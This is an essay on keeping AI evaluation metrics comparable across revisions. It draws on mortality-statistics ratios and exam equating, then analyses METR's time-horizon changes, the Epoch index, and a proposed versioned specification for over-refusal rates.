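Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* applies the comparability ratio to septicemia. The state recorded 376 deaths in 1999, against an adjusted 379 in 1998. Dividing 379 by the ratio gives an original 1998 count of about 318, so comparing the published counts would have shown an 18% rise, although the adjusted figures barely differ. Wisconsin's margin of about 4 deaths covers only the uncertainty in the ratio. The number of deaths also varies by chance by about 38 either way from year to year, so even a count of 400 would have been weak evidence of a rise.

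The reliability of a ratio depends on which records were coded under both versions. The study covered 80% of the year's deaths, and the coding software had rejected most of the missing certificates. By publication, staff had coded only 13,703 of the more than 450,000 rejected certificates by hand. CDC, the US public health agency, also warns that the ratios may not suit particular age groups, races or sexes, because the mix of causes differs between them.

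Splicing can also give impossible results when the figures are percentages. The invented laboratory's refusal rate rose from 30% to 45% when it began counting partial answers, a ratio of 1.5. Applying this ratio to a second model with an old rate of 80% gives 120%. Adding the 15-point difference instead gives 95%, and multiplying the odds of refusal by the same factor as for the first model gives 88%. All three methods fit the one model in the overlap perfectly, so the laboratory has to score more models under both definitions before it can choose a method.

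### A survey question about AI

In November 2025 the US Census Bureau changed its survey of businesses to ask whether firms used AI in any business function, rather than "in producing goods or services". Under the old wording, about 9% of firms used AI at the end of June 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports 18% under the new wording, for November 2025 to January 2026.

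Some of the apparent doubling in adoption over about six months probably came from the new question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows the rate staying between 17% and 20% from December to May. If adoption under the old wording had also grown by 3 points in the second half of 2025, it would have risen from 9% to 12%, and the other 6 points of the jump would have come from the new question. That is only a guess, because the rates under the two wordings may grow at different speeds. A survey can measure the effect directly by asking a random half of firms each version in the same weeks. If 12% said yes to the old version and 18% to the new one, the ratio of new to old would be 1.5.

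*The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, by the financial software company Ramp, gives two reasons for calling the old figure an undercount, but only the first supports that description. A software firm unsure whether it produced "goods or services" could have answered no when it should have answered yes, which is a measurement error. The second reason is that the old question left out AI used in finance, sales and customer service. Those uses were outside the question's scope, so including them changes what is measured.

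### Exams with shared questions

An exam board that writes new questions each year can't tell from the average score alone whether the exam became easier or the candidates became better. It can separate the two by repeating some questions in both years' exams, and then convert scores from one exam to the scale of the other. Examiners call this conversion equating.

If equally able groups take two versions, X and Y, linear equating matches scores that are the same number of standard deviations from the mean:

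y = mean of Y + (SD of Y / SD of X) × (x − mean of X)

When the groups differ in ability, the board can apply this formula twice, first from X to the shared questions and then from the shared questions to Y.

| | Mean on full exam | SD | Mean on shared questions | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, version X | 60 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Second year, version Y | 62 | 12 | 14 | 3 |

A score of 70 on X is one standard deviation above the first year's mean, which corresponds to 15 on the shared questions. In the second year, 15 is a third of a standard deviation above the mean, which corresponds to 62 + 12/3 = 66 on Y. So 70 on X is equivalent to 66 on Y. Y was the harder exam, but its average was higher because the second-year candidates were better. Without the shared questions, the board would have assumed the two groups were equally able, converted 70 to 74, and concluded that Y was easier.

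Examiners can also equate tests with the Rasch model, the simplest of a family called item response models. A common extension adds a number, a, for how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × (ability − difficulty)

Suppose an analyst replaces every ability and difficulty, x, with Ax + B, where A is positive, and divides every a by A. The right-hand side stays the same, so any set of answers fits both scales equally well. Separate analyses of two tests therefore produce abilities on scales that differ by an unknown A and B.

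Analysts can calculate A and B from the questions the two tests share. If three shared questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5 on the new one, each new value is twice the old value plus 0.5, so A is 2 and B is 0.5. An ability of 1.2 on the old scale is then 2.9 on the new one. Real estimates don't fit a line exactly, so analysts often take A from the ratio of the difficulties' standard deviations and B from their means.

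### Which methods work for AI?

All these methods need overlapping measurements, a stable common element, a published uncertainty, and a body with the authority to make the change. AI evaluators can meet each condition at least partly.

How a laboratory can overlap the old and new versions of a metric depends on what changed. Statisticians can recode a death certificate decades later, and a laboratory can likewise rescore stored responses after a developer has withdrawn the model. The comparability ratio therefore suits a new grader, a new rule for partial answers or a new aggregation rule. A new harness or budget changes the responses themselves, so rescoring stored ones isn't enough, and the laboratory has to run both set-ups while the model is still available.

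A laboratory can store an open model and rerun it on its own hardware for years, even if the developer withdraws it, much as metrologists kept the prototype kilogram. One prototype was enough only because mass is a ratio scale. Evaluators need several reference models of different abilities, because a new harness may help weak models more than strong ones. They also have to add stronger models before the oldest fail every task.

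Equating relies on shared questions staying equally difficult, so leaks threaten it. Suppose two of ten shared questions leak, and newer models find each of them 3 units easier on the Rasch scale. The average difficulty of the ten falls by 0.6 units, and an analyst who assumes it hasn't changed will overestimate every newer model's ability by that amount. On a question that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, this error raises the predicted chance to 65%. The analyst can spot the two leaked questions and drop them because their results don't match those of the other eight, but if eight leak, the two sound questions will look faulty instead.

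A ratio is harder to reuse for AI models because their behaviour can change quickly. In 2001, Anderson and colleagues published a ratio based on deaths in 1996 for use with figures from 1998, which worked because causes of death change slowly. The invented laboratory's ratio of 1.5 came from a model that gave 60 refusals and 30 partial answers to 200 requests. Suppose its successor, trained to give safe partial answers, gives 30 refusals and 60 partial answers. Its rate is 15% under the old rule, which counts only refusals, and 45% under the new one, which also counts partial answers. The ratio is now 3, whereas the old ratio would have predicted a rate of 22.5% under the new rule. The laboratory would need a new ratio for each generation of models.

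Error also accumulates with each revision. If each link between versions has an independent standard error of 2 points, a chain of nine links has a standard error of 2 × √9 = 6 points. Metrologists avoid this by going back to a physical constant every time. Evaluators have no such constant, but they can link each new version directly to the same stored responses or reference models instead of to the previous version.

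AI evaluators can easily state the uncertainty, but they need to be careful about claiming that two versions agree within it. When the kilogram was redefined, the old and new definitions agreed to one part in 100 million. With 200 requests, a new grader could raise a refusal rate by 5 points and still be within the usual margin of error. Comparing the graders case by case is a much stricter test. If the new grader adds 12 refusals and removes 2 on the same 200 responses, the rate again rises by 5 points, but the standard error is only 1.8 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

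Authority is the condition that AI evaluation meets least well. National laboratories changed their volts on the same day because they already recognised an international committee that could set the date. The Census Bureau could change its question alone because it runs the survey, and a developer can likewise redefine its own refusal rate. But the developer benefits from a flattering result, and no body has authority comparable to the committee's to make several developers switch together.

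## What happened when AI metrics were revised?

METR can redefine its time horizon on its own, and in 2026 it changed the calculation at least three times. In January it replaced part of its test suite and switched to a new harness. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, and in November it added much longer tasks. For the January change, it published both old and new results for several models, so outsiders can check how well the two versions agree.

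### From test results to a horizon

METR starts by finding out how long its tasks take people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an estimate. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The model's 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope, β, determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, the 50% horizon is still 4 hours, but the model completes 80% or more only of tasks that take 15 minutes or less.

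METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that belong to a family of similar tasks. In a family of four, each task counts half as much as a task on its own. To calculate a confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws new samples of families, tasks and attempts from its data and refits the curve to each sample. The interval shows how much the horizon might have differed if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind.

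What the horizon means depends partly on the tasks, because a different mix could give the same model a different horizon, even with the same curve and the same human experts. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result.

### New tasks and a new harness

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task suite, TH1, with TH1.1. People took 8 hours or less on most TH1 tasks, so the best models were running out of tasks they couldn't do, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which increased the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 tasks. Some revisions changed the task's description or scoring, others changed the estimate of how long the task takes a person, and 13 changed both. Only 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new suite, were the same in both versions.

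The number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the range of plausible values for the best models. For example, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated how long the other 26 take.

METR also switched from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. To measure the effect of the switch, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs, and ran three of those models on the new tasks with both programs too. Those three have a horizon, in minutes, for every combination of tasks and software.

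| | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Neither the new harness nor the new tasks made much difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. Switching to Inspect lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones, so a harness correction that METR estimated on one suite would have been wrong for the other. For GPT-4o, either change alone reduced the horizon from about 9 minutes to 6, and both together reduced it to 5. The share of that fall attributed to the harness depends on which change is counted first.

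METR concluded that the new tasks and random variation between runs caused most of the differences, and that the harness caused relatively little. When it compared the five models' scores on each of the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, and the other three showed no significant difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of those three, even though its horizon changed the most in minutes, from 122 to 164. Comparing results case by case is therefore a better way to test a new harness than comparing horizons, as it is for a new grader.

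### Seven models measured both ways

METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had a TH1 horizon. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and the oldest, such as GPT-2, would have needed significant changes to the harness. METR left out other models because they were far behind the best models when released. It published the old and new estimates side by side for seven models. The table gives these in minutes, with METR's intervals in brackets and ratios based on the percentage changes it reported.

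| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | 1.55 |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | 1.18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | 1.07 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | 0.43 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | 0.65 |

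If TH1.1 had changed only the unit, every ratio would be the same. They run from 0.43 to 1.55, so no single factor converts the old estimates into the new ones. A more flexible conversion does better. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the seven pairs gives

new horizon ≈ 0.35 × (old horizon)^1.26

with both horizons in minutes. Its largest error is for the later GPT-4, for which it gives 5.2 minutes instead of 3.6. But the exponent depends almost entirely on the two versions of GPT-4. For the other five models alone it is about 1.03, and multiplying their old horizons by 1.23 works nearly as well. Seven pairs are too few to choose between these conversions, especially with no model between 9 and 56 minutes. GPT-4o is some help, because it also fell by nearly half between the old set-up and the new one, which suggests that the new suite was harder on weak models generally.

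The wide intervals could account for most of these changes. Only one new estimate, 3.6 minutes for the later GPT-4, falls outside its old interval, which started at 4.0. But this test is lenient, because each interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while TH1.1 kept 155 of the 170 old ones, many in revised form. If the old suite happened to be unusually hard for GPT-5, the new one probably is too, and much of that error cancels when the two estimates are compared. The ratios are therefore less uncertain than the intervals suggest. METR released the data for both versions, so an analyst could measure the ratios' uncertainty by drawing the same random samples of shared tasks for each version.

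The seven models are in the same order in both versions. The intervals show clearly that both GPT-4 versions are below the other five models, but they give little evidence about the order within each group. The intervals for o3 and Claude Opus 4 overlap for most of their length, and the two GPT-4 versions are now only a tenth of a minute apart.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) offers a possible reason why the weak models' horizons moved so much. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Fithian dropped this assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose almost steadily for longer tasks. If 4-minute and 8-minute tasks are about equally hard, a slight change in a model's results can double or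 halve its horizon. All the GPT-4 estimates lie between 2 and 30 minutes.

Fithian's result also means that a ratio of horizons isn't a ratio of AI abilities, even though human time is on a ratio scale. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier for an AI model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### How 165 days became 131

Many readers care more about how fast horizons are growing than about any single model's horizon. METR summarises this growth rate as a doubling time, and the January revision changed some doubling times much more than others.

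| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 196 days (6.5 months), with TH1 figures for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) | 89 days (2.9 months) |

The conversion in the previous section closely predicts METR's revised doubling time for the trend since 2023. With an exponent of 1.26, each doubling on the old scale becomes 1.26 doublings on the new one, so the doubling time should fall from 165 days to 165 / 1.26, or 131 days. The close match is partly luck, because METR fitted its trends to more models than these seven, and to somewhat different models in each version. The revised doubling time is about 20% shorter, which makes growth about 26% faster, although METR described progress as 20% more rapid. Horizons grow 4.6-fold a year on the old figures and 6.9-fold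 on the new ones.

The trend since 2019 hardly changed, but this is weaker evidence that the two versions agree than it seems, because METR had no TH1.1 results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used their TH1 horizons in the new series. That assumes their horizons would have stayed the same, although those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. At one doubling every 196 days, horizons doubled about 12.6 times between early 2019 and late 2025. If the three oldest models' horizons had also halved, the same period would have included roughly one more doubling, and the doubling time would have been nearer 182 days. The effect may have been smaller, because METR added no new very short tasks, which matter most for the oldest models.

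Readers can easily mistake a difference between time periods for the effect of a new version. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presented TH1.1 as news that METR's estimates of progress had become much faster, and compared the trend since 2024 with the old doubling time of 7 months. But the 7-month figure covers the whole period since 2019, and it did not change in TH1.1. The doubling time for models since 2024 was already 109 days under TH1, so the new version accounts only for the drop from 109 to 89 days.

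*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times can be much steadier than the horizons used to calculate them. Allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks always changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and an error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but one that grows or shrinks with task length does. ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error of the second kind, which would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

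METR thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones because it had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks. It called this a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" and thought a better suite was worth it. It also wrote that the revision had shown the importance of defining which distribution of tasks it wants to measure. Until METR does so, the suite itself defines what is being measured, just as a fixed set of 200 requests can define a refusal rate, so METR was right to give the new suite a different version number.

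### A correction under the old number

Before 3 March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every fitted curve shallower than the data justified. This made the best models' horizons too long. These models complete most of the suite, so METR has little data on tasks they fail more often than not, and a curve that falls too gently from their many successes reaches 50% at too long a task length. Weak models' horizons came out too short.

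Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and METR published a comparison for all its models. It kept the name TH1.1 and recorded the correction in the dated list of updates on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The definition hadn't changed, since METR was still estimating the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. But people who copied a recent model's horizon in February and in April could report different numbers, both labelled TH1.1. The January revision did get a new version number, though it changed some models' horizons by less than 20%, such as 7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. A patch number, such as TH1.1.1, would have let readers tell the two sets of results apart without treating the correction as a new definition.

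METR's post about the mistake also shows that a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR recalculated the horizon as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, it fell to 9 hours. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, which keeps it above 50% at longer task lengths. A developer could therefore fix a model's careless mistakes and see its headline horizon fall. The 80% horizon rose, as one would expect, almost doubling to more than 2 hours.

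METR tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to just over 7 hours, mainly because the model did very well on a few public tasks about optimising AI systems. The version of the curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting used one slope for all models rather than a separate slope for each. METR could adopt that version as a better way to measure the same quantity. But with so few tasks near 12 hours, the shape of the curve partly determines the estimated horizon, so the metric's name would need to include the curve METR used.

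These differences mostly stay within METR's intervals, which for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, suggested that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might therefore be a statistical artefact, and quoted David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." An interval that wide is a reason not to read much into one model's horizon, but the version number should still record the change, because the correction moved all the strongest models in the same direction.

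### Tasks that take a week

In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then, none of which took longer than 30 hours. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update Kinniment and colleagues published for METR on 20 November includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

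The 3.6-month doubling time is longer than TH1.1's 2.9 months for models since 2024 but shorter than its 4.3 months for models since 2023, so whether growth looks faster or slower than before depends on the starting date. It also happens to match TH1's figure since 2024, which came from different tasks and older models. Newsroom America and Faisal both write that the original chart showed a doubling about every four months, but METR's first published trend, in March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months. A reader of either article would think that the growth rate had barely changed since the first chart, although the headline doubling time had almost halved.

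The 3.6-month doubling time also depends on the human times for the longest tasks. Suppose the best model's horizon rises from 5 hours to 40 in 10.8 months, which is three doublings, or one every 3.6 months. If the tasks at the upper end really take people half as long as METR estimates, the horizon has reached only 20 hours, which is two doublings, or one every 5.4 months. An error of this size would be unremarkable, since METR calculated in its March analysis that about 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length. It also found that estimates for the longest tasks are more likely to be too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Adding longer tasks that nobody has timed can therefore steepen the trend by itself.

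The open-ended tasks raise a different problem. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model may fail a two-hour judgement task but complete a 40-hour programming task, so if METR counts both kinds towards the horizon, the fitted horizon depends on how many of each the suite contains. If METR leaves out the open-ended tasks, the horizon covers only work whose results are easy to check. Either choice is defensible, but a one-week horizon means something different under each. To avoid mixing the two kinds of task, METR could publish a separate result for each.

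To link horizons from an old suite to those from a much harder one, an evaluator needs models that pass some tasks and fail others on both suites. A weak model fails nearly all the new tasks and a strong one passes nearly all the old ones, so neither can be used to compare the suites. Progress is fast enough that few models stay in the useful range for long.

### An index that revises its own past

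The Epoch Capabilities Index is designed to address this difficulty. A benchmark can't show which of two models is better if both score zero or both score 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, therefore use a statistical framework to combine many benchmarks. The method is similar to equating exams through shared questions, except that the benchmarks share models instead. If some models have scores on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, the framework can estimate how much harder the second one is, and then place models that never took the same test on one scale.

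New benchmarks can therefore change old scores. Suppose an index has one benchmark, on which model A scores 50% and model B 88%. On the Rasch model's log-odds scale, B is 2 units ahead. The publisher then adds a harder benchmark, on which A scores 12% and B 73%, a gap of 3 units. If the index weights both benchmarks equally, B's lead becomes 2.5 units, although nobody has changed either model or rerun the first test.

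This avoids the break in the series that comes from stitching old METR horizons onto new ones, because the index estimates every model's score together from all available results. But a score quoted last year may no longer match the current table, so each edition needs a date or number, and anyone calculating a growth rate has to take both scores from the same edition. METR keeps TH1 and TH1.1 separate, so old quotations stay correct, but readers have to work out the conversion themselves.

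Linking benchmarks doesn't make equal gaps on the index represent equal amounts of progress. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another.

Some forecasters convert index scores into time horizons anyway. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that about five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. A 15-point gain would then mean a horizon eight times as long. The rule comes from models that METR has tested, and it may fail for stronger ones. It also depends on the versions of both measures. If 80% horizons had changed in January by the same formula as the seven 50% horizons, each old doubling would have become 1.26 new ones, and the rule would have changed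 from five points per doubling to about four.

Naam compared such converted horizons with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, models completed tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after he allowed for ambiguous or unsolvable requests, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The converted horizons were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can check. The gap is a reason not to treat a METR horizon as a measure of everyday work, but it doesn't show that METR's figures are wrong for its own tasks. OpenAI also changed its method between its first data release in September 2026 and the longer series it published in November, so anyone measuring growth from these figures should take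 the start and end points from the same release.

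## What should a versioned definition contain, and who is writing them?

METR gave its January revision of the time horizon a new version number but didn't do so for its March correction, which changed some models' horizons by more than the revision did. A version number helps readers only if it identifies a written definition and changes by a known rule. According to NIST, many AI evaluations lack even a precise statement of what they measured.

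### Twelve entries

A definition needs an entry for every choice that can change the score of an unchanged model. The table lists twelve such choices, each with an error that can result if its entry is missing.

| Entry | What it settles | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What a reader may conclude from the figure | A comparison of whole products passes for a comparison of models |
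| What counts | The event in the numerator and the unit in the denominator | A journalist turns a share of users into a number of conversations |
| Items or population | A fixed list, or a kind of request and a way to sample it | A laboratory drops easy requests and its refusal rate rises |
| Policy | The dated text that separates allowed from disallowed requests | A developer lowers its over-refusal rate by forbidding whatever its model refuses |
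| System and safeguards | The model alone, or the model behind its filters | Filters hide a model that rarely refuses by itself |
| Harness and budget | Prompts, tools, tokens and time | A larger token cap turns a 2-hour horizon into a 14-hour one |
| Grader | Whose verdict is final, and which program estimates it | A few false alarms more than double an over-refusal rate |
| Aggregation | How attempts, subjects and severities combine | The same attempts give a refusal rate of 44%, 85% or 97% |
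| Uncertainty | Which sources of error the margin covers | A buyer applies the margin for one test to a whole subject |
| Exclusions | How failed requests and cheating affect the score | One model's horizon is 11, 71 or over 270 hours |
| Owner | Who may change the definition | A company moves a threshold as its own model approaches it |
| Change log | What changed, when, and by how much scores moved | Figures from February and April differ under one label |

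The claim should come first because it determines several other entries, including the harness. For a claim about safeguards, OpenAI recommends testing with the strongest credible attack that the expected adversary could mount within a stated budget. A refusal rate measured on plain, direct requests supports only a claim about requests of that kind.

Some entries in a definition fix a value, and others list what the evaluator should report with each result. For example, the definition of an over-refusal rate specifies whether the filters are on, but the evaluator reports which model was tested, because the rate can apply to any model. The definition also gives the method for calculating the margin of error, which the evaluator reports with each result.

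The owner can also leave an entry open on purpose. A definition for comparing whole products might let each company choose its harness, as long as the company describes that harness with every result. Readers then know that some of the difference between two scores may come from the harness. If the definition has no entry for the harness, they may assume that everyone used the same one.

### When the number should change

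A number with three parts can tell readers what they may do with two figures.

| Example | What the owner changed | What a reader may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 | A correction that leaves scores alone | Compare the figures directly |
| 1.0.1 to 1.1.0 | The way of measuring the same quantity; scores move, but the owner has published a link | Convert, then compare |
| 1.1.0 to 2.0.0 | What the metric counts, or anything that moves scores in a way nobody can link | Compare only results that someone has scored under both versions |

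The owner first asks whether the change alters what the metric counts. If it doesn't, the owner applies both versions to the same responses, or runs the same models under both, to see whether the scores differ.

The International Network recommends a different scheme, which classifies changes by the kind of edit. That scheme suits people who maintain test code, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on scores. Under it, METR's March correction would count as a patch because it fixed a bug. A patch number would have distinguished February's figures from April's, but a reader used to harmless patches might still have compared them directly. Under the rule proposed here, the correction would have changed the second number, because it moved scores and METR published a comparison. The January revision would have produced TH2.0, because METR replaced part of the task suite, which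 defines what METR measures.

A change in what the metric counts should get a new first version number, even if no score changes. Two definitions of refusal could agree when the change is made and later differ on a new model, as the old and new definitions of the kilogram could differ over time.

The owner needs a way to test whether an update "leaves scores alone", because a language model used as a grader may label the same response differently on different runs. Suppose the owner runs the old grader twice on 800 stored responses, and the two runs disagree on 6. If an updated grader disagrees with the old one on 7, there is no sign that the update changed anything. If they disagree on 30, the owner should change at least the second number in the version, even if the two graders' totals match. An update's effect may still appear only when a later model is evaluated. The owner should then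 issue a new version number and add a note to the old entry in the log.

The owner also needs to test a published link on models that weren't used to make it. For example, the owner could derive a conversion from five models and try it on three others. If the errors are larger than a score's usual margin of error, the conversion isn't good enough, and the change needs a new first number. Some harness upgrades would therefore be more disruptive than their developers expect, because a harness can help weak and strong models by different amounts.

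### A specification for an over-refusal rate

The invented developer that tested its model on 1,000 requests could define its over-refusal rate as follows.

| Entry | Over-refusal rate, version 2.0.0 |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often the product withholds something that the developer's policy allows. The rate does not compare companies |
| What counts | A response to an allowed request that withholds all or part of what the policy allows. A complete answer with a warning does not count |
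| Items or population | The allowed requests in a random sample of 1,000 customer requests about chemicals and medicines. The developer draws a new sample each year |
| Policy | The usage policy of 1 September 2026. Two reviewers label each request as allowed or disallowed, and a third settles disagreements |
| System and safeguards | The product as customers use it. A block by a filter counts as a full refusal unless another model answers, in which case the grader scores that answer |
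| Harness and budget | The standard system prompt and default reasoning setting, no tools, one message and one attempt |
| Grader | The majority verdict of three trained people, under grading guide 2.0. Grading program B estimates their verdict |
| Aggregation | Over-refusals divided by allowed requests |
| Uncertainty | A 95% margin for sampling, with the program's error rates on allowed requests beside it |
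| Exclusions | Requests that still fail for technical reasons after three retries. Each result gives their number |
| Owner | The developer's evaluation team proposes changes, and an outside evaluator approves them |
| Change log | Public, with scores under the old and new versions for at least two models |

The change log for this metric uses all three parts of the version number. The sample contained 800 allowed requests, and the developer kept the model's responses and rescored them at each revision.

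| Version | Change | Over-refusals among the 800 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | Counts full refusals only; grading program A | 20 | 2.5% |
| 1.0.1 | Corrects a misprint in the grading guide | 20 | 2.5% |
| 1.1.0 | Program B replaces A and finds four full refusals that A missed | 24 | 3.0% |
| 2.0.0 | Partial refusals also count | 64 | 8.0% |

The link between 1.0.1 and 1.1.0 is weak if it consists only of "add half a point". That correction is based on four responses, so its standard error is about 0.25 points, half the size of the correction itself. Rescoring each older model's stored responses would make conversion unnecessary. The developer should convert figures only for models whose responses it no longer has, and mark those figures as estimates.

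The first number changes in version 2.0.0 because no fixed conversion from the earlier version's results would work. For example, the next model might refuse outright less often but give many more incomplete answers to the same 800 requests.

| | Full refusals | Partial refusals | Version 1.1.0 | Version 2.0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 24 | 40 | 3.0% ± 1.2 | 8.0% ± 1.9 |
| Next model | 8 | 88 | 1.0% ± 0.7 | 12.0% ± 2.3 |

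From the current model to the next, over-refusal falls by two-thirds under the first definition and rises by half under the second. A reader who saw only the current model's rate under the first definition and the next model's rate under the second would conclude that over-refusal had quadrupled.

Separate counts of full and partial refusals are more useful than either rate, because users can apply definitions the developer didn't anticipate. For example, a user who considers a partial refusal half as bad as a full one can calculate a rate of 5.5% for the current model and 6.5% for the next, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

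### What existing guidance asks for

NIST released AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The International Network's later guidance still cites that initial draft. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST wants evaluators to document a result's intended use, the ability they are trying to measure, and whether the benchmark measures it directly or only as a proxy. NIST also wants them to report standard errors or confidence intervals and avoid claims that go beyond the test.

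Smith also reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less effective for subjective ones. Deciding whether a response is harmful or a refusal was justified is partly subjective, so NIST's guidance will probably be least useful for harm and refusal rates, which depend most on written definitions.

Capability thresholds may get more specific guidance. In November 2026 NIST asked for comments by 22 February on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring the additional help a model gives a person, or "uplift". "SI" is short for super intelligence.

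The next table compares three other efforts. The last column combines Evaluation Cards with *Every Eval Ever*, which supplies the cards' data on individual test runs.

| Entry | International Network | OpenAI's playbook | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Purpose and the ability in question | Capability, comparison or safeguards | Goals and tested constructs |
| Items | What each benchmark covers, its difficulty and its format | Enough detail to show what the tasks test | The benchmark and the part of it |
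| System and safeguards | Model version, provider, safeguards on or off | Model, reasoning setting, tools, safeguards | Model identity and release details |
| Harness and budget | Prompts, sampling settings, number of trials | Harness, turns, tokens, retries, time and cost | Prompt template, temperature, maximum length |
| Grader | Rubric, the judge's logs, a check against people | Scoring method | Scoring and its validation |
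| Aggregation and uncertainty | Aggregation method and standard errors | Attempts, and expected cost per success | Metric, such as accuracy |
| Exclusions | Cheating and faulty runs | Refusals, cheating, leaks and broken tasks | Contamination and gaming |
| Changes | Semantic version, and changes during tuning | Changes of harness between evaluations | Whether a benchmark is current, deprecated or superseded |

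The overlap between the first two columns and NIST's draft is not independent agreement. The network built on the draft, and the US centre that wrote it says the network's preliminary consensus reflects many of the centre's own efforts (NIST, 2026).

OpenAI gives the most detail on exclusions. It says a report should state how many samples were compromised by refusals and how confirmed cases of cheating affected the score. OpenAI also cites METR's January revision as a good example, because METR reported the change and tested models again under the new set-up. But OpenAI's list of details to report doesn't include a version number.

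The International Network asks evaluators who refine a test to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on results. This record is almost a change log, but it covers tuning before a result rather than changes between published results. The network also tells evaluators to tune on one set of items and report results on another. The same precaution would help a definition's owner choose between two wordings, since the wording that looks best on one set of responses may not look best on another.

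Neither the network nor OpenAI asks evaluators to name the policy behind a refusal test or the owner of a metric. Both details matter more for an over-refusal rate than for a maths benchmark.

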